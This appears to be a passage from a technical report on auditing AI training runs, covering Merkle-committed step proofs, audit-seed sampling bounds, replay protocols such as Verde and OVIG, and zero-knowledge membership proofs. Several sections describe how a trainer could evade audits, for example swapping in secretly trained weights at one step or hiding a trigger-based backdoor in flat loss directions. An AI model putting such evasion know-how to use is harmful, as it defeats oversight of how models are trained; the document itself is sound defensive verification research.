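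## What a continuity proof between training steps requires

The genesis proof covers only the first of the 100,000 training steps in the run that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for their estimates. For the later steps, they write that "a continuity proof needs only paths for the relevant batch and layer weights". This proof, which they also call the in-training step proof, shows that the committed state after a training step follows from the committed state before it, under the declared rule and batch.

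The quoted sentence covers only the Merkle paths, which are a small part of a continuity proof. Suppose a trainer publishes one root over its weights after step 500 and another after step 501, but the second set of weights is random noise. Every path under both roots is still valid, because the trainer did build a tree over the noise. To show that training produced the second set of weights from the first, someone also has to check the arithmetic of step 501.

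### What determines the next state

A training step is a function:

```
(W_t+1, O_t+1) = Step(arch_spec, t, W_t, O_t, B_t, r_t)
```

W is the weights, O the optimiser state, B the batch and r any random numbers the step uses. A continuity proof has to tie each input and both outputs to something the trainer has already published, then check that the training step produces those outputs from those inputs. If the trainer leaves an input uncommitted, it can adjust that input afterwards to fit the new weights it published.

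In their formal definition, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require each step's commitment to cover the optimiser state as well as the weights. In their main text, however, they derive the new weights from only the old weights and the gradient (the direction and size of the correction for each weight), which is enough for the simplest optimisers but not for Adam. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* commits to both of Adam's running averages and checks their update at every step.

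The committed dataset and the shuffling seed in arch_spec must determine the batch. The checker works out which positions belong to step t and opens them under R(dataset). Without this rule, a trainer could prove a correct step on dataset sequences of its own choosing, using some a hundred times and others never. *OVIG* applies the same principle by letting both the trainer and the checking committee reconstruct the batch schedule from the published task before training starts.

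Some training methods use random numbers. Dropout, for example, switches off a random part of the network at each step. The trainer has to derive these numbers from a master seed in arch_spec, using a separate label for each step and component. Other components keep state from earlier steps, and the trainer must commit to that state as it does to the optimiser state. One example is the factor in dynamic loss scaling, which multiplies the error so that small numbers do not round to zero and is adjusted when numbers overflow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their protocol certifies nothing about a component that the trainer leaves out of the declared schedule.

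The trainer commits to intermediate values so that the auditor can check a small part of a training step without redoing the whole step. During training, the trainer publishes six Merkle roots per layer, one each for the layer's input, its output, and four tables from the attention operation, which combines information from different tokens. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, these tensors total about 35 GB across the 405-billion-weight model, and a GPU takes 0.3 to 0.45 seconds to hash them.

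All six come from the forward pass. To check a change in the weights, the auditor also needs the error signals that the backward pass sends from layer to layer. The two-machine example includes roots over gradients, but the 35 GB estimate does not. Adding one error-signal tensor per layer would increase the hashing by about a quarter (calculated).

### One block of weights through one step

Consider a leaf that holds two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, which both feed the same output number. The batch has two tokens. The first token supplies the inputs 1 and 2, and the second supplies 3 and −1. According to the backward pass, the error signal at the output is 0.2 for the first token and −0.1 for the second. Each weight's gradient is the sum, over all tokens, of the input times the error signal:

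```
g1 = 1 × 0.2 +   3  × (−0.1) = −0.1
g2 = 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) =  0.5
```

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, here 0.1:

```
new w1 =  0.50 − 0.1 × (−0.1) =  0.51
new w2 = −0.20 − 0.1 ×   0.5  = −0.25
```

To check this, the auditor's program opens the two old weights under the old weight root, the four inputs under the root over the layer's input, and the two error signals under the root over the backward pass. It reads the learning rate from arch_spec and recomputes the four lines. It then opens the same leaf under the new weight root and compares it with the result.

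Adam needs more. It keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. With the usual default settings, which *Compare different SG-Schemes based on large least square problems* (2025) lists, the update is:

```
new m = 0.9 m + 0.1 g
new v = 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
new w = w − η · [new m / (1 − 0.9^t)] / ( √[new v / (1 − 0.999^t)] + 10^−8 )
```

Here η is the learning rate and t is the step number. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing them by 1 − 0.9^t and 1 − 0.999^t corrects for this, as *Adam* (2014) explains. Suppose the example is the second step of a run, and the gradients at the first step were 0.3 and 0.5.

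| Value | First weight | Second weight | How the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | −0.20 | Opens it under the old weight root |
| Old m | 0.03 | 0.05 | Opens it under the old optimiser root |
| Old v | 0.00009 | 0.00025 | Opens it under the old optimiser root |
| Gradient | −0.1 | 0.5 | Recomputes it from the opened inputs and error signals |
| New m | 0.017 | 0.095 | Recomputes it and compares it with the new optimiser root |
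| New v | 0.00009991 | 0.00049975 | Recomputes it and compares it with the new optimiser root |
| New weight | 0.46 | −0.30 | Recomputes it and compares it with the new weight root |

Plain gradient descent raises the first weight to 0.51, but Adam lowers it to 0.46 because the earlier gradient still dominates the average. A checker without the old m could not tell which direction was right. A trainer free to choose the old m could justify almost any result. For example, replacing 0.03 with −0.178 moves the weight to 0.90.

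The optimiser's arithmetic is a small part of the work. Based on calculations from the constraint counts in the 2026 proposal, it takes about 1,300 constraints per weight, while a single weight's gradient takes 184,000 over 2,048 tokens and 14 billion over a full batch of 156 million tokens. A 64 KB leaf holds 32,768 weights, so the checker can check only a sample of them.

### Getting the same bits twice

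The example uses exact decimals, but GPUs round, so a rerun matches the published roots only if it reproduces every bit.

Rerunning an ordinary training step does not always give bitwise identical results. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and each adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition varies from run to run, and the rounding varies with it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) attributes the differences mainly to this order. The remedy is to fix the order, which makes some processors wait for others.

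When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested deterministic training on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the slowdown grew with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through attention, which takes up a larger share of the work as sequences get longer. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that the deterministic mode of a widely used implementation can reduce the throughput of that operation by 37.9%. Their scheduling makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster.

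The 1.6% to 8.2% range may not hold for larger models. In the test, each GPU stored a share of the weights but did whole matrix multiplications. Frontier runs often also split individual multiplications across the GPUs in a machine, and these GPUs must add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for this addition is not deterministic for messages above 128 MB, and that the two deterministic settings lose 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. They expect a custom routine to remove most of this loss, and think the GPUs could hide much of the rest by communicating while they compute. They have not tested either idea on a full training run.

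*OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a much larger slowdown for a training run designed to be fully auditable. On a single machine, its reproducible GPU routines reached 3.3% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed, about a tenth of what optimised routines achieve. On six machines, the run was still about five times slower than standard PyTorch. *OPEN-1B* used a separate set of reproducible routines on a cluster with slow links, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues kept Nvidia's fast routines and fixed their settings. The lower figure, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, is the better guide to what a large developer could achieve. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a recent Chinese model, as deterministic end to end, so determinism at that scale seems practical.

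### Why each step needs a new tree

The trainer needs the weights themselves to compute the new weight root. Nobody can compute it from the old weight root and the gradient root alone, because the hash of 0.50 and the hash of −0.1 do not combine into the hash of 0.51. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the new weight root "a deterministic function" of those two roots, which is true only in the sense that each root fixes one set of values.

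Ordinary training changes weights in practically every leaf, so the trainer has to rehash all 810 GB. Adam's two averages add another 3.2 TB if each takes four bytes per weight. The work grows in proportion to the size of the model, but it is manageable when the cluster shares it. Across 16,384 GPUs, each would hash about 250 MB per step, which takes 2 to 3 milliseconds at the speeds given earlier (calculated).

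Updating a few blocks takes much less computation. If only the sixth leaf of an eight-leaf tree changes, the trainer recomputes only h6, h56, h5678 and the root. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) design a commitment for model weights around such updates in *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning*. The computation per update grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, and they timed batches of 1,024 changes.

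The stated reason for the design is that weights change often in training, but the saving from logarithmic updates applies to each changed position separately. A model with 12.4 million leaves has a tree 24 levels deep, so updating every leaf one at a time would take 24 times as many inner hashes as rebuilding the tree (calculated). Logarithmic updates suit small edits, or fine-tuning that leaves most of the model fixed. In pre-training, only the auditor's spot checks need a logarithmic number of hashes.

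### Linking layers and linking steps

A spot check is useful only if a false value cannot disappear between two checks. Within a step, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the roots published for the two must be equal if they use the same layout. This prevents a trainer from proving the sixth layer correct on an input that the fifth layer never produced. The auditor can compare the roots for every layer and every step without opening any of them.

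A proof of one operation assumes that its input root is correct, so a false input can be detected only by checking the neighbouring link. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore offer proofs of different depths. On 1,024 GPUs, proving one operation takes about 20 seconds and costs $12, while proving six consecutive layers takes about 11 minutes and costs $360.

Steps need a similar link, since the weights and optimiser state at the end of one step must be those at the start of the next. The trainer also joins the steps' records into a hash chain:

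```
anchor_0 = H( "ANCHOR/INIT" ‖ h_commit )
anchor_t = H( "ANCHOR/LINK" ‖ anchor_t−1 ‖ Com_t ‖ tag_t ‖ t )
```

Com_t is the root over everything the trainer commits to at step t, and tag_t is the network device's record of that step's traffic. Altering the record of step 500 would change every later anchor, so a signature on the last anchor covers the whole record. The links in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead contain the hash of the update, the learning rate and details that identify the batch.

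The hash chain fixes the order and content of the record, but a trainer can chain roots over noise as well as over real weights. Arithmetic checks must therefore establish that each step is correct. Together, the chain and the checks imply that if the starting state is as declared and the final state is not what the declared training would produce, at least one step must be false.

A trainer may need to falsify only one step to cheat. In a run of 100,000 steps, the trainer could secretly train another model, swap in its weights at step 50,000, and continue honestly from there. The other 99,999 steps would pass any check of their arithmetic.

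### The audit seed

The auditor cannot afford to prove every step, so it checks a random sample, which has to stay secret until the trainer can no longer change its record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues arrange this with an audit seed:

1. Before training, the auditor picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it.
2. During training, the trainer publishes the record of each step and extends the hash chain.
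3. After the last step, the auditor signs the final anchor, which freezes the record.
4. The auditor opens the seed, and both parties use it to calculate which steps, layers and entries to check.

The commitment must be binding as well as hiding, so that the auditor cannot pick a different sample after reading the record. The audit seed must also be separate from the seed that shuffles the data, because the trainer knows the shuffling seed from the start. Cankaya uses the same order in the design for rival states, where checkers draw random samples from records that both sides have already committed to.

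The 2026 proposal departs from this order for two large intermediate tensors in each layer. To save hashing during training, the trainer computes and publishes their roots only when the auditor challenges the step. By then the seed is open, and in the formal definition the seed also determines which entries the checker will examine. A trainer could fill those entries with correct values and adjust the rest to reach a false output. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the entries with fresh randomness after the late roots arrive. In the proposal's informal description of matrix checks, the auditor chooses entries after seeing the result, but the formal definition does not include a second draw.

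### How much cheating a sample catches

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability ε that a false run passes the audit. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
ε ≤  T · ε_bind
   + k_step · [ (1 − a_layer)^k_layer + k_layer · N · (1 − a_entry)^k_entry ]
   + (1 − a_step)^k_step
   + (1 + k_step) · ε_proof
   + ε_seed + ε_sampler + ε_signature
```

Each k is the number of items the auditor checks, each a is the share of such items that are false, T is the number of steps, and N is the number of matrix products per layer. The first line is the chance that the trainer opens a commitment to different data. The second is the chance that the auditor samples a false step but misses the false layers or entries in it. The third is the chance that the sample contains no false step. The fourth is the chance that the proof system accepts a false statement. The last covers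 a predicted or altered seed, a flawed sampling function, and a forged signature.

The cryptographic terms should be tiny, so the sampling terms matter most. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the third line gives 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^−5. This result depends heavily on how many steps are false. The table assumes 1,000 sampled steps in a run of 100,000 (the middle two rows are calculated).

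| False steps | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The first row covers a trainer that swaps in secret weights at a single step. An auditor relying on sampling alone would have to check 99,000 steps to catch the swap with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and call their scheme "detection-grade".

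An additional check, not part of their protocol, could make it harder to swap in weights from a separate run in a single step. An auditor could open a few random weights before and after every step and look for jumps, and the trainer would not have to prove any gradients. Adam moves a weight by at most a few multiples of the learning rate in one step, while weights from a separate run would usually differ by far more. The trainer could avoid a jump by spreading the swap over many steps, but ordinary sampling would then be more likely to catch a false step.

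The 4.3 × 10^−5 figure also holds only if the auditor recognises every false step it samples. If each false step is wrong in only one of the model's 126 layers, and the auditor checks one random layer per sampled step, the chance of catching at least one false step drops from 99.996% to about 8% (calculated).

The strongest detection figure and the lowest cost figure describe different audits. Checking every layer requires a full-step proof, and 1,000 of those would cost about $14 million. The $326,000 audit includes only ten. If 1% of steps are false, ten full-step proofs have a 10% chance of including one of them (calculated). That audit also runs thousands of smaller checks, but they help only to the extent that a false step is wrong in many places.

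A recursive proof, in which each step's proof also confirms the proof of all earlier steps, would remove the third line of the bound. A false step could no longer go undetected because it wasn't sampled, although the checks within each step would still rely on sampling unless they also became exhaustive. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), early proofs of training covered only randomly sampled steps, and later work combined proofs recursively across steps for moderate-sized models. At the 2026 proposal's prices, proving all 100,000 steps of a frontier run would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget, with only 2,048 tokens checked per step (calculated).

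### Keeping the data long enough to open it

The roots take up little space, but the trainer also needs the data they commit to in order to answer a challenge. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose storing the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which takes 81 TB at 810 GB per step. They describe the trainer loading the stored weights and running a single forward pass. That is enough to check activations, but a continuity proof also requires the backward pass and the optimiser state. Adding Adam's averages at four bytes each brings the storage for 100 steps to about 400 TB, and all 100,000 steps would take about 400 PB (calculated).

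The alternative is to save full checkpoints at intervals and recompute the steps between them. For the replay to match the published roots, the trainer must also have committed to its position in the dataset, the state of any random components, the GPU routines and number formats it used, and the seed schedule.

This saves storage but requires more computation. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the checkpoints take about 4 PB, and answering 1,000 random challenges requires rerunning about 37% of the training run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the rerun falls to about 5%, but the checkpoints take about 40 PB (all calculated). The $326,000 estimate excludes the cost of these reruns.

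Auditing in windows avoids both problems. The auditor commits to a new seed before each window of, say, 100 steps. At the end of the window, a signed certificate fixes the window's record. The auditor then reveals the seed, and the trainer proves the sampled steps before deleting their data. A public source of randomness can replace the auditor's seed if both sides agree on it beforehand.

The proofs may take longer than the window. At the proposal's figure of about 10 million GPU-hours for the run, 100 steps take about 37 minutes on 16,384 GPUs (calculated), while a full-step proof takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs. The trainer would need to keep the data for the sampled steps until their proofs are finished. Windows also need firm deadlines and a public log to show the order of events. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues caution that the bound above applies to a single freeze at the end of training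 and does not automatically carry over to windows.

In either version, the auditor must treat a failed opening as a failed audit. If the auditor drew another step whenever the trainer reported lost data, a trainer could claim to have lost the data for every false step and never be caught. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same rule to failed replays, late proofs and a trainer that withdraws after the seed is open.

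This rule can also fail an honest trainer. GPUs occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. The published roots would then cover the faulty result, which a correct replay does not reproduce. If each error falls in a different step, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 63% to 99.996% chance of including at least one (calculated). If an auditor excused these failures, a cheating trainer could blame its own on hardware errors. Telling hardware errors from deliberate changes is one of the proposal's open problems.

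## Finding one false step by replay: optimistic training, Verde and OVIG

An auditor who samples 1,000 steps from a run of 100,000 has a 1% chance of catching a single false step. Repeating the whole run will reveal it, because the false step changes the later weights. The auditor and the trainer then need only a short exchange of hashes to find where their runs first differ and who was right.

Cryptographers call such schemes optimistic because a result stands unless another party disputes it. In some blockchain systems, participants first pay a deposit, then one of them posts a result and the others have a limited time to claim a different one (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). A program on the blockchain settles any dispute and penalises whoever posted the wrong result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adapts this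 idea to neural network training, starting from a "verification game" that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner designed for blockchains.

### Searching two trees for the first disagreement

A client who becomes suspicious of a model it ordered asks an auditor to repeat the training on other hardware. The trainer gives the auditor the data, the model's design, the settings and the random seeds. The trainer and the auditor each hash the model's weights at the same regular intervals and build a Merkle tree over their own hashes, so each leaf represents the whole model at one point in the run.

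If the roots match, all the checkpoints match and the audit ends. If they differ, the parties work their way down the trees. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the trainer cheated between the fifth and the sixth, so that the last three all differ:

```
root     differs
h1234    same       h5678    differs    → look under h5678
h56      differs                        → look under h56
h5       same       h6       differs    → dispute lies between checkpoints 5 and 6
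```

At each level the auditor compares the left-hand value first and goes right only if it matches, because it is looking for the earliest difference. The match at h1234 shows that the first four checkpoints all agree. The trainer can't make up answers, since each pair of hashes it sends must hash to the value it gave one level higher.

Each level of the tree takes one round, so a run with 2^20 (about a million) checkpoints needs 20 rounds after the root comparison. If the trainer sends two hashes per round, it sends 1,280 bytes in total (calculated). Sending all the leaves at once would take only 34 MB, so the saving in traffic hardly matters. The tree is more useful as a commitment, because its 32-byte root binds the trainer to all its checkpoints before the search begins.

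A judge with little computing power can then repeat the training between the two checkpoints. A trainer who refuses to answer within the time limit fails the audit. The published algorithm has a gap because each leaf is a hash of the weights alone. With an optimiser such as Adam, the judge would also need the running averages at the fifth checkpoint, and no hash in the tree covers them.

### Keeping two kinds of GPU in step

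The search works only if two honest runs produce matching results. Making a run repeatable on one type of GPU isn't enough because, as *OPEN-1B* explains, another type may split up the same sums differently or translate the same operation into different machine instructions. The search would then end at a step that both parties had carried out honestly.

Srivastava and colleagues first have both parties calculate in 64-bit floating point and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Two GPUs' results usually differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, and rounding removes the difference. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

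Rounding can enlarge a tiny difference between two GPUs' results. At two decimal places, the trainer's 0.12499999 rounds down to 0.12, while the auditor's 0.12500001 rounds up to 0.13. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way and also gets 0.12.

However, the auditor can't always copy the trainer's rounding direction. Suppose the trainer gets 0.12000001 and rounds down to 0.12. An auditor who gets 0.11999999 and also rounds down gets 0.11. The log therefore has a third entry, "ignore", which the trainer writes when its value is already close to the rounded one. The threshold for "close" can vary with the type of layer.

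Srivastava and colleagues tried this on three Nvidia GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 language model on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights in every pairing of GPUs. Without the logs, the runs diverged despite the extra precision. Even with a shared random seed, PyTorch's generator gave the same numbers on every GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, so they built longer lists from shorter ones.

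| Per training step | ResNet-50 (23 million weights) | GPT-2 (117 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logs | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

The slowdown is modest, but the logs are enormous. The full ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps and would produce 7.5 TB of logs for a model whose weights take up 92 MB (calculated). The method looks impractical for frontier pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to commit to six tensors per layer, which in the 405-billion-weight model together contain about 17.5 billion numbers per sequence. The packing achieves 1.6 bits per decision, so a batch of 156 million tokens would need about 270 TB of logs for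 one step (also calculated).

Almost all of the log goes unused. In a ResNet-50 step, the auditor used about 25 of 456 million entries. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, made corrections unnecessary in both tests, though coarser rounding also slowed training. Srivastava and colleagues hope that better predictions of where GPUs diverge will shrink the logs.

The logs also give the trainer a little freedom, because the auditor follows the trainer's choices near the midpoint. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could work out the 2^n models that result from n such choices and pick the one it prefers. All come from the declared data and procedure, and they differ very little. Models trained on different GPUs were a distance of 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in different orders. Such small differences make it hard to plant a chosen backdoor this way, although Srivastava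 and colleagues leave a full analysis to later work.

### Verde: narrowing the dispute to one operator

For a large model, even the training between two checkpoints is too much computation for a judge to repeat. Dispute protocols for ordinary programs can narrow a disagreement to a single processor instruction, but they must update a Merkle path at every write to memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes this as unsuitable for computations as large as machine learning. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) stops the search at a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication.

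In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, a referee, who may be the client, first looks for the first step where the runs differ. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so hashing after every step would be slow. Each trainer instead stores, say, 20 checkpoints spread over the run and sends their hashes to the referee. The trainers then rerun the stretch where the hashes first diverge, with 20 new checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until the stretch is one step long.

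For 2^20 steps this takes five rounds (calculated), and the reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5% of the run. Using 100 checkpoints per round cuts the reruns to about 1% but raises the storage for the 8-billion-weight model from 640 GB to 3.2 TB at 32-bit precision, excluding the optimiser state (calculated).

#### What the trainers commit to

The second phase treats a training step as a graph of operators, which covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser's updates. For each operator, a trainer fills in a record with:

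- the type of operator and its settings
- the operators it takes inputs from and sends outputs to
- a hash of each input tensor, including any weights
- a hash of each output tensor

The hashes of these records, in a fixed order, form the leaves of a Merkle tree. Its root is the checkpoint hash the trainer sent in the first phase. The referee recomputes that root from the record hashes, so a trainer can't defend one calculation in the first phase and a different one in the second. The referee then compares the two trainers' lists of hashes and asks both trainers to open the first record on which they differ.

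#### What the referee checks

If the records name different operators or connections, the referee checks them against the client's specification. This catches a trainer who left out a layer or used the wrong optimiser, and needs no arithmetic.

If the trainers' hashes for an input differ, the referee checks where that input came from. Weights and optimiser state come from the checkpoint at the start of the step, which both trainers accept. For these, the referee asks each trainer for a Merkle path from its hash to the checkpoint's root, and only the honest trainer can provide one. An input from another operator in the same step must appear among the outputs in that operator's record, which both trainers also accept.

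If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee receives the input tensors and runs the operator to determine which output is right.

The check on inputs can also catch a trainer who swaps in secretly trained weights at a single step, which random sampling would almost always miss. If the second trainer is honest, one Merkle path is enough to expose the swap, and the referee doesn't have to handle any weights.

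Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and that the largest operator, once split, needs dozens of megabytes of memory. Frontier batches would require much finer splitting. With 156 million tokens per batch, the layer input needed to calculate one matrix's gradient takes about 5 TB in the 405-billion-weight model (calculated). The protocol allows further rounds that divide an operator into smaller ones.

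#### Operators that give the same bits everywhere

Verde uses a library called RepOps instead of rounding logs. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps to carry out floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so the GPU can work on many entries at once. Within each sum, the GPU adds the terms one after another.

This leaves part of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. The extra time is around 200% for matrices 256 numbers wide. For large matrices it is about 35% on an Nvidia T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090, although the introduction to *Verde* gives a figure below 30%. Whole models show a similar spread:

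| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion weights), fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two trainers, each taking 67% longer than an ordinary run, together do 3.3 times the work of that run (calculated). Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, so replay requires far less.

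All these tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas developers train large models at lower precision on many GPUs. *CertiSum* (2026) partly addresses this limitation. It gets identical bits from AMD and Nvidia GPUs, even when the work is divided differently among machines. It uses a 4-bit number format whose products have so few digits that a 32-bit sum often needs no rounding, and without rounding the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Where rounding might be needed, it switches to slower exact routines, but training is still often faster than in the common 16-bit format.

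The slowdown from fixing the order of operations has also shrunk. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a performance loss of up to 20%, then reports compiler changes that bring 19 of 27 GPU routines within 10% of their unrestricted speed. Exact replay across different hardware therefore looks more practical than it did when Verde appeared.

### OVIG: replaying segments with a tolerance

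The other option is to let honest results differ slightly. *TAO* (2025) keeps the search for a disputed operator but allows each operator a calibrated margin of error. It then settles the dispute using either a mathematical bound on rounding error or a committee vote.

*OVIG* uses a tolerance for training and drops the search altogether. It is designed for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model:

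1. The client publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain, together with the training rules, the random seeds and the tolerance.
2. The trainer saves its state every s steps. After training, it publishes a root over the final model and another over the sequence of saved states.
3. A hash of those roots and a public random value that appears later decides which segments to check.
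4. The trainer opens the saved states at both ends of each chosen segment. Every member of a committee replays the segment from its starting state and compares the result with the committed end state.

Neighbouring segments share a saved state, so the trainer can't swap weights between them. If a majority of the committee rejects any segment, the trainer loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

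#### Why it compares gradients

The committee computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the weights from its replay and once with the trainer's committed weights. It then sorts the differences by size and checks them at about two dozen percentiles, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. The limit at each percentile is three times the difference that honest replays on different GPUs reached in earlier runs.

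Gradients also take account of what a change does to the model's errors:

```
difference in gradient = H × (difference in weights)
```

H is the average curvature of the loss (the measure of the model's error) between the two sets of weights. Two changes of the same size can therefore give very different signals, depending on how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

#### What the tests caught

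The tests covered four models, including Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The simulated trainer skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated at lower precision than declared, or altered part of the input, such as one token in a text. In each test it tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments, and the gradient check detected all 200.

A more careful attacker tried to flip 100 answers on which the model was nearly undecided. With no check, it flipped 86% of them for Qwen3-4B. It flipped none when it had to stay within the tolerance. A check on the distance between weights, as in the older Proof-of-Learning scheme, missed every attack on Qwen3-4B once segments were 2,000 steps long. Ordinary benchmarks cannot replace the tolerance check either. In a separate test, the attacker flipped all ten of its chosen answers in an image classifier, whose accuracy fell only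 from 93.14% to 93.06%.

These results don't cover every kind of tampering. By the formula above, a change in a direction where the loss is flat leaves the gradient unchanged. A backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger might be such a change, because the batch used for the check is unlikely to contain the trigger. The careful attacker varied only the strength of one harmful direction and didn't search for flat ones. *OVIG* limits its claim to deviations that show up in the gradient and excludes attacks on the optimiser state.

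The replay is essential. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statistics of the trainer's gradients could expose fraud without a replay. Every detector it tried rated fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics as no more suspicious than honest runs. Rerunning random segments from Merkle-committed checkpoints caught the fabricated runs, though only on models with up to 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mostly because the verifier first trained its own reference model.

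A tolerance can also cause honest trainers to fail an audit. When the tolerance came from one dataset and the training used another, *OVIG* rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments. One rejected segment is enough to fail the audit, so at the 1.1% rate an honest trainer would fail 42% of audits that check 50 segments (calculated, treating segments as independent). Most other changes of setup led to rejection rates of 0.1% or less.

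#### Costs and deposits

*OVIG*'s storage and compute estimates assume a million-step run that trains only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights with a stateless optimiser. Saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. *OVIG* estimates a total overhead of 14.3% with a committee of five and 5% of segments checked. Five members who each replay 5% of the run replay a quarter as many steps as the run contains, so *OVIG* must either assume that replay is faster than training or count parallel work only once. In the same setting, *OVIG* estimates that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take over a thousand times as much storage.

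Checking 5% of segments leaves a 95% chance of missing a single false one, so the scheme relies on the deposit to make cheating unprofitable. At a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of false rejection, each extra dollar of private benefit from cheating requires about $21 more in deposit (calculated from *OVIG*'s formula). A deposit may deter a cloud company tempted to save on computing, but it is hard to see what amount would deter a developer hiding a frontier model from a regulator.

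### What the second party has to hold

| | Srivastava and colleagues | Verde | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the training | An auditor, in full | At least one other trainer, in full | A committee, in sampled segments |
| What they hold | Starting weights, all data, seeds, rounding logs | Starting weights, all data, seeds | Starting weights, data for the segments, saved states |
| Who settles a dispute | A judge, who reruns a short stretch | A referee, who runs at most one operator | The committee's majority |
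| Who must be honest | One auditor | One trainer | Most of the committee |
| Chance of catching one false step | Near certain | Near certain | 5% if the committee checks 5% of segments |

The near-certain detection in the first two columns depends on an honest replica. If all the trainers in Verde return the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee doesn't check it. If they are all dishonest but disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues therefore call for a pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre. Someone also has to pay for the replica even when it finds nothing wrong, which for a frontier run means a second training budget.

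Unreported GPU errors cause a further problem at that scale. Two honest trainers' results would diverge at the first such error, and the referee would correctly find that one trainer had miscalculated. A frontier run is expected to have at least a hundred of these errors, so a protocol that relies on exact replay would almost always find honest trainers at fault unless it had some way to excuse or repair the errors.

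A replica also exposes the training data and weights to whoever runs it. Verde's referee needs only a few hashes and one operator because another trainer has already repeated the run, using the full dataset and the weights. Srivastava and colleagues accept that their method works for a closed model only if the trainer is willing to give the auditor the weights. *OVIG* makes the starting model and the dataset public and offers no privacy for data during an audit.

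A frontier developer is unlikely to give its weights and data to a competitor, and few other organisations have the hardware to repeat the run. Zero-knowledge proofs need no replica but take much more computation. Cankaya proposes replay in isolated rooms inside the data centre, which would limit who can see the data. But this replay covers only random samples, so the odds of catching a single false step are again low.

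## Proving membership without showing the batch: zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer runs the checks itself and sends the auditor a short proof that they all passed, instead of letting others replay the run. The auditor can then confirm that a batch came from the committed dataset without seeing the batch, its hash or its position.

### The membership statement

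The trainer proves that it knows a leaf and a path that lead to the published root. The root and the number of leaves are public. The leaf and the sibling hashes are private, and the leaf's position can be public or private.

A hidden position makes the calculation slightly harder, because the position decides which side each sibling goes on. The trainer therefore supplies the position's binary digits as private values, and the proof covers these equations at every level of the tree:

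```
b · (1 − b) = 0
left   = (1 − b) · node + b · sibling
right  = b · node + (1 − b) · sibling
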